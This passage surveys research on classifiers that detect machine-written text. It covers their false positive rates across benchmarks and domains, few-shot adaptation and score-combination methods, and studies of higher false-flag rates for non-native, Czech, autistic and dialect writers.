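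Longformer slightly outperformed RoBERTa on MAGE. Its developers had credited its ability to read 4,096 tokens, but Shen and colleagues conclude that such a long input is unnecessary, since RoBERTa came close with 512. MAGE is a weak test of this because its average text, at 264 words, fits within RoBERTa's limit.

### MAGE and its unseen domains

*MAGE* (2023) uses human texts from ten existing datasets, including forum arguments, Yelp reviews, news, short stories, Wikipedia paragraphs and scientific abstracts. Each of the 27 generators continued human texts, given their first 30 words. OpenAI's models also wrote texts from a topic alone, and from a topic plus a description of the source, such as "BBC News". The developers normalized punctuation and removed line breaks, which rules out some of the formatting cues that affect other datasets.

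Even on familiar domains and generators, the fine-tuned encoders wrongly flagged many human texts at their default thresholds:

| Encoder | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.9% | 98.3% | 0.97 |
| BERT-large | 19.0% | 93.3% | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-base | 27.7% | 95.3% | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa-large | 29.2% | 98.4% | 0.98 |
| Longformer | 17.2% | 98.3% | 0.99 |

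One reason for the false positives is that the training set has more machine texts than human ones, which biases a classifier towards the "machine" label. But when the team trained Longformer on equal numbers of each, its false positive rate fell only to 14.6%, and it missed 7% of the machine texts instead of 2%. Three linguistics students did worse than any of the encoders, labelling 39% of the human texts as machine-written and catching 48% of the machine ones.

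On unseen domains, Longformer's FPR was 62%, although its AUROC was still 0.93. MAGE lowered the FPR to 17% by moving the threshold. It used 0.1% of the training data from each unseen domain, only four texts for the forum Change My View, and then applied one average threshold to all domains. The share of machine-written texts detected fell from 99% to 81%. A detector with a 17% FPR would still flag about 154 of the 900 honest essays in the example above.

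Shen and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, training on nine domains and testing on the tenth, for each domain in turn. The average AUROC was 0.934, but TPR at 1% FPR was only 58.8%, compared with 80.1% when all ten domains were in the training data. This TPR ranged from 86.6% on Change My View to 27.4% on XSum news.

RoBERTa was also extremely confident. It gave 99.4% of the 10,000 texts in the ten tests a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of those scores were on the correct side. Almost all of these errors were human texts labelled as machine-written. RoBERTa gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95, and at most about 110 of the 5,000 machine texts a score of at most 0.05. MAGE had reported nearly the same failure in Longformer three years earlier, so the newer training recipe had not fixed it.

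As with DeBERTa-v3 on ELI5, the AUROC stayed high because most machine texts scored even higher than the human texts. Shen and colleagues set the threshold for 1% FPR using the test texts themselves. Someone who had no human texts from the new domain and ran the detector at a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag at least 60.4% of the human-written essays, or about 544 of 900.

Raising a detector's threshold does not reliably prevent false positives if the threshold was chosen without the kind of human text being classified. *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) reproduces figures from the RAID benchmark for several published detectors. The RoBERTa detector for HC3 wrongly flagged 15.8% of RAID's human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 10.4% at 0.95.

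### From one benchmark to another

Shen and colleagues also ran each benchmark's RoBERTa detector on the other three benchmarks. Each cell gives AUROC, then TPR at 1% FPR:

| Trained on | IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
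| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

The detector from MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, so a small group of human texts must have been scored as more likely to be machine-written than nearly all the machine texts. It did well on the peer reviews, although it had trained on only 1,000 texts.

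Pooling the training data helped little. On each benchmark, the best detector trained on the other three was compared with the best detector trained on a single benchmark. Pooling raised AUROC by 0.04 on MIRAGE and by 0.005 or less on IntelLabs and MAGE, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.828 on FAID.

The MAGE detector transferred much better to HC3. Without any adaptation, it averaged an AUROC of 0.988 across HC3's five English sources and caught 89.6% of ChatGPT's answers at 1% FPR, with a low of 82.0% on medicine. Shen and colleagues describe this as a harder test than holding out a MAGE domain because both topic and generator change, but the two collections overlap a good deal, since both contain answers from Explain Like I'm Five and text by the model behind ChatGPT. HC3 is also easy, as Guo and colleagues' four-number baseline had shown.

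### Adapting to a domain with twenty texts

Shen and colleagues tried to repair the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Updating all 355 million weights on 20 texts would risk memorizing them, so they froze RoBERTa-large and added small trainable matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A frozen matrix *W* of 1,024 by 1,024 weights becomes:

*W* + 2*BA*

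Here *B* has 1,024 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 1,024 columns. The team added one such pair to each of two attention matrices in every layer. These pairs and the classification head have about 2.6 million trainable parameters, 0.7% of the model.

They then looked for starting values *θ* from which a few training steps would produce a good detector for any domain. The method is called first-order model-agnostic meta-learning, and it repeats these steps 2,000 times:

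1. Draw ten human and ten machine texts from a training domain and take three gradient steps on them, starting from *θ*. The result is *θ*′.
2. Compute the loss of *θ*′ on 16 other human and 16 other machine texts from the same domain, and the gradient of that loss at *θ*′.
3. Average these gradients over several domains and use the average to update *θ*.

An exact version would also calculate how *θ*′ changes with *θ*, which requires second derivatives. The first-order version skips this and applies the gradient at *θ*′ directly to *θ*. To adapt to a new domain, the program takes the same three gradient steps on the 20 labelled texts.

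Adaptation raised the average TPR at 1% FPR on held-out MAGE domains from 58.8% to 62.5%, but lowered the TPR on three of the ten domains. It moved the scores of many human texts towards 0, which reduced confident false positives. On HC3, it lowered the average TPR from 89.6% to 86.0%.

Using 5, 20 or 50 labelled texts per class instead of ten made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain comes from the starting values rather than the particular texts. But they ran this check on HC3, where adaptation did not improve TPR, and never used fewer than five texts per class, so the check does not show how much the labelled texts contribute on harder domains.

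### Weighting by confidence

The team's other repair combines the original detector's score *p* with the adapted detector's score *q*:

combined score = *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, with *w* = 2|*p* − 0.5|

The weight is 0 when the original detector is undecided and 1 when it is certain. This raised the average TPR at 1% FPR to 69.0%:

| Held-out domain | Original | Adapted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
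| Change My View | 86.6% | 87.0% | 88.8% |
| Explain Like I'm Five | 66.2% | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.2% | 58.4% | 66.0% |
| ROC short stories | 37.4% | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Scientific abstracts | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 69.2% | 72.0% | 78.8% |
| TLDR news | 62.6% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| WritingPrompts stories | 55.2% | 73.8% | 83.2% |
| XSum news | 27.4% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
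| Yelp reviews | 50.8% | 54.8% | 62.4% |
| Average | 58.8% | 62.5% | 69.0% |

The paper reports an improvement on all ten domains. That is true of AUROC, but TPR fell on Explain Like I'm Five.

The formula gives the original detector the most weight when it is most confident, even though its confident scores were so often wrong. As a result, the formula overturns almost none of them. When *p* is above 0.5, *w* equals 2*p* − 1, so the combined score is lowest at *q* = 0, where it equals (2*p* − 1)*p*. This exceeds 0.5 whenever *p* is greater than (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Every human text with an original score of at least 0.95 therefore keeps a combined score of at least 0.855, even if the adapted detector gives it a score of 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined detector still wrongly flags at least 60.4% of the human texts, which undoes the benefit of adaptation at that threshold.

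The gain comes from reordering texts near the top of the scale. If *p* = 1 − *ε* for a small *ε*, then:

combined score ≈ 1 − (3 − 2*q*)*ε*

Combining the scores leaves a text's distance from 1 unchanged if *q* is 1 and triples it if *q* is 0. Suppose a human text has *p* = 0.998 and *q* = 0.30, and a machine text has *p* = 0.996 and *q* = 0.95. The original detector ranks the human text higher. The combined scores are 0.9952 for the human text and 0.9956 for the machine text, so a threshold between them separates the texts correctly. Finding that threshold again requires human texts from the domain.

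The gain may also be slightly inflated, because the team chose this formula after comparing it with alternatives on the same ten domains and with a single random seed. The alternatives were nine fixed weights, the best of which reached 63.6%, and a version that swapped the two detectors' roles, which reached 49.7%. The formula also doubles the computation per text.

### Non-native writers of English

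Errors may depend on who wrote the text as well as on what kind of text it is. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum, written for the TOEFL English proficiency test, and on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The average FPR was 61.2% on the TOEFL essays and 5.2% on the US essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

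The team attributed the false flags to low perplexity, which means that a language model gives a text's words high probabilities. People with a smaller vocabulary tend to choose more predictable words, and the essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT revised the TOEFL essays to sound more native, their average flag rate fell to 11.8%, so the detectors cleared most of them even though ChatGPT had rewritten them. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7%.

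The study is historically important, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuned encoders. The samples are small, and the two groups differ in age, topic and type of test as well as in first language. Six of the seven detectors were commercial or public web services, and the seventh was OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

The gap has narrowed in at least one newer commercial product. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) ran the detector Plagramme on the same essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with how predictable the essays were, so predictability probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

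*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) makes a better-matched comparison, using essays that US students wrote for standardized assessments, with about 4,000 each from English learners and other students. Desklib, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large and one of the four detectors tested, had a recall of 0.77 for English learners and 0.85 for the others. If recall here means the share of human essays that the detector labelled human, as the paper's discussion implies, Desklib wrongly flagged 23% of the learners' essays and 15% of the others'. The other three detectors also did worse on the learners' essays, by two to six points. All these gaps are in the same direction as the Stanford result but far smaller.

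Li and Wan studied 5,138 essays by 2,569 people, mostly Asian learners of English and only 73 of them native speakers, along with machine-written essays that imitated each writer's background. Their detectors included the HC3 RoBERTa, which they did not train further. A writer's English proficiency and language environment affected accuracy for nearly all the detectors, while the effect of gender and field of study varied. But 92% of the texts were machine-written, so a difference in accuracy may mostly reflect how well the detectors identified those texts.

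### Editing a manuscript

Comparing groups of people always mixes language with topic and purpose. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided part of this problem by comparing two versions of the same document. An editing service supplied 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each with a version that a native-speaking editor had revised. About 105,000 pairs date from before 2023, so almost any "machine" label on them is a false positive. With every detector at a threshold of 0.5, the shares wrongly flagged were:

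| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (RoBERTa) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE's detector | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Professional editing more than halved the false positives from MAGE's detector. The detector's average score fell by 0.03 in the most lightly edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most heavily edited fifth. Author and content stayed the same, so the wording alone accounts for the change. Editing had the opposite effect on Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on word probabilities. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it does not measure a gap between native and non-native speakers.

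The 93.1% false positive rate for the GPT-2 detector is doubtful. In the RAID figures that Li and Wan reproduce, the base version wrongly flagged 6.6% of human texts at the same threshold, and the large version flagged 2.9%. Academic prose may be harder for the detector to classify, but swapping its two output labels would also turn a false positive rate of 7% into 93%. Nothing in the paper shows that the labels were swapped, though the figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

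### A different result in Czech

Al Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned a Czech relative of RoBERTa on newspaper, fiction and non-fiction texts and on GPT-4o's versions of them. On similar texts its FPR was 0.3%. They then tested it on essays by non-native and native writers of Czech. In a second version, they added random characters and changed the spacing during training and testing, so that the detector could not depend on such details:

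| Writers | Essays | FPR, plain | FPR, with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native, at least two years of study | 450 | 47.6% | 32.6% |
| Native schoolchildren | 450 | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| Non-native, proficient | 29 | 89.7% | 75.9% |
| Native, aged 16 to 18 | 29 | 62.1% | 66.2% |

The plain detector seems to favour native writers, partly because of a formatting accident. The schoolchildren's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which the training data lacked. When the team replaced them with ordinary spaces, the children's FPR rose to 57.6%, higher than the non-native writers'. With random noise, the larger non-native group had a lower FPR than the children. In the groups of 29, the difference was not statistically significant.

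Although there was no consistent gap between the groups, the detector wrongly flagged at least a third of the essays in nearly every one. It also flagged 35% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, even with the random noise.

In Czech, however, non-native writers produced less predictable text than native ones, which Al Ali and colleagues attribute to grammar and spelling errors. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but in Czech, which has many word endings, the opposite effect of errors seems to matter more. Results on English learners therefore may not apply to learners of other languages.

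### Other groups of writers

Autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI, and sometimes attribute this to their formal or repetitive style. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When the researchers cut about 33,000 of the longer posts to 300 words each, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, so differences in length do not explain the gap.

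The difference is statistically significant but small, at four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Forum membership only roughly indicates who is autistic, and some posts date from after 2020, so a few may have been machine-written. Results from a GPT-2 detector are weak evidence of how newer detectors would classify the same posts.

In BAID, the differences between racial groups were mostly small. Desklib's recall was 0.86 on essays by white students, 0.87 for Black students, 0.85 for Hispanic students and 0.82 for Asian and Pacific Islander students. It was 0.65 for American Indian students, but that group had only 184 essays. Recall was 0.81 for students with disabilities, compared with 0.84 for others.

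Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. Desklib's results do not explain that difference, which may come from teachers' own suspicions or from other detectors.

Desklib did much worse on informal writing. In the dialect data, its recall was 0.20 on African American Vernacular English, 0.26 on Singaporean English and 0.35 on Standard American English. Its recall was 0.12 on sentences in Gen Z slang and 0.41 on their standard equivalents. Many of these texts are single sentences or short messages, which are hard to classify in any dialect. The low recall on the standard versions suggests that length causes much of the problem, but the gap between the slang sentences and their equivalents suggests that style adds to it.

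Classifiers can also mislabel formal writing by native speakers. Smirnov found that the HC3 RoBERTa flagged 56% of formal student essays at a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, suggests why such different groups might be affected. Researchers usually compare writers by first language, dialect or demographic group, but the groups may also write under different conditions. An exam with a set topic and a fixed structure makes anyone's prose more regular, and language learners write many such exams. The paper cites a test of sixteen systems by Stowe and colleagues, in which the systems labelled English learners' essays machine-written more often, and argues that part of such a gap may come from the writing task. Testing this would require native speakers and learners to write both exam essays and free text.
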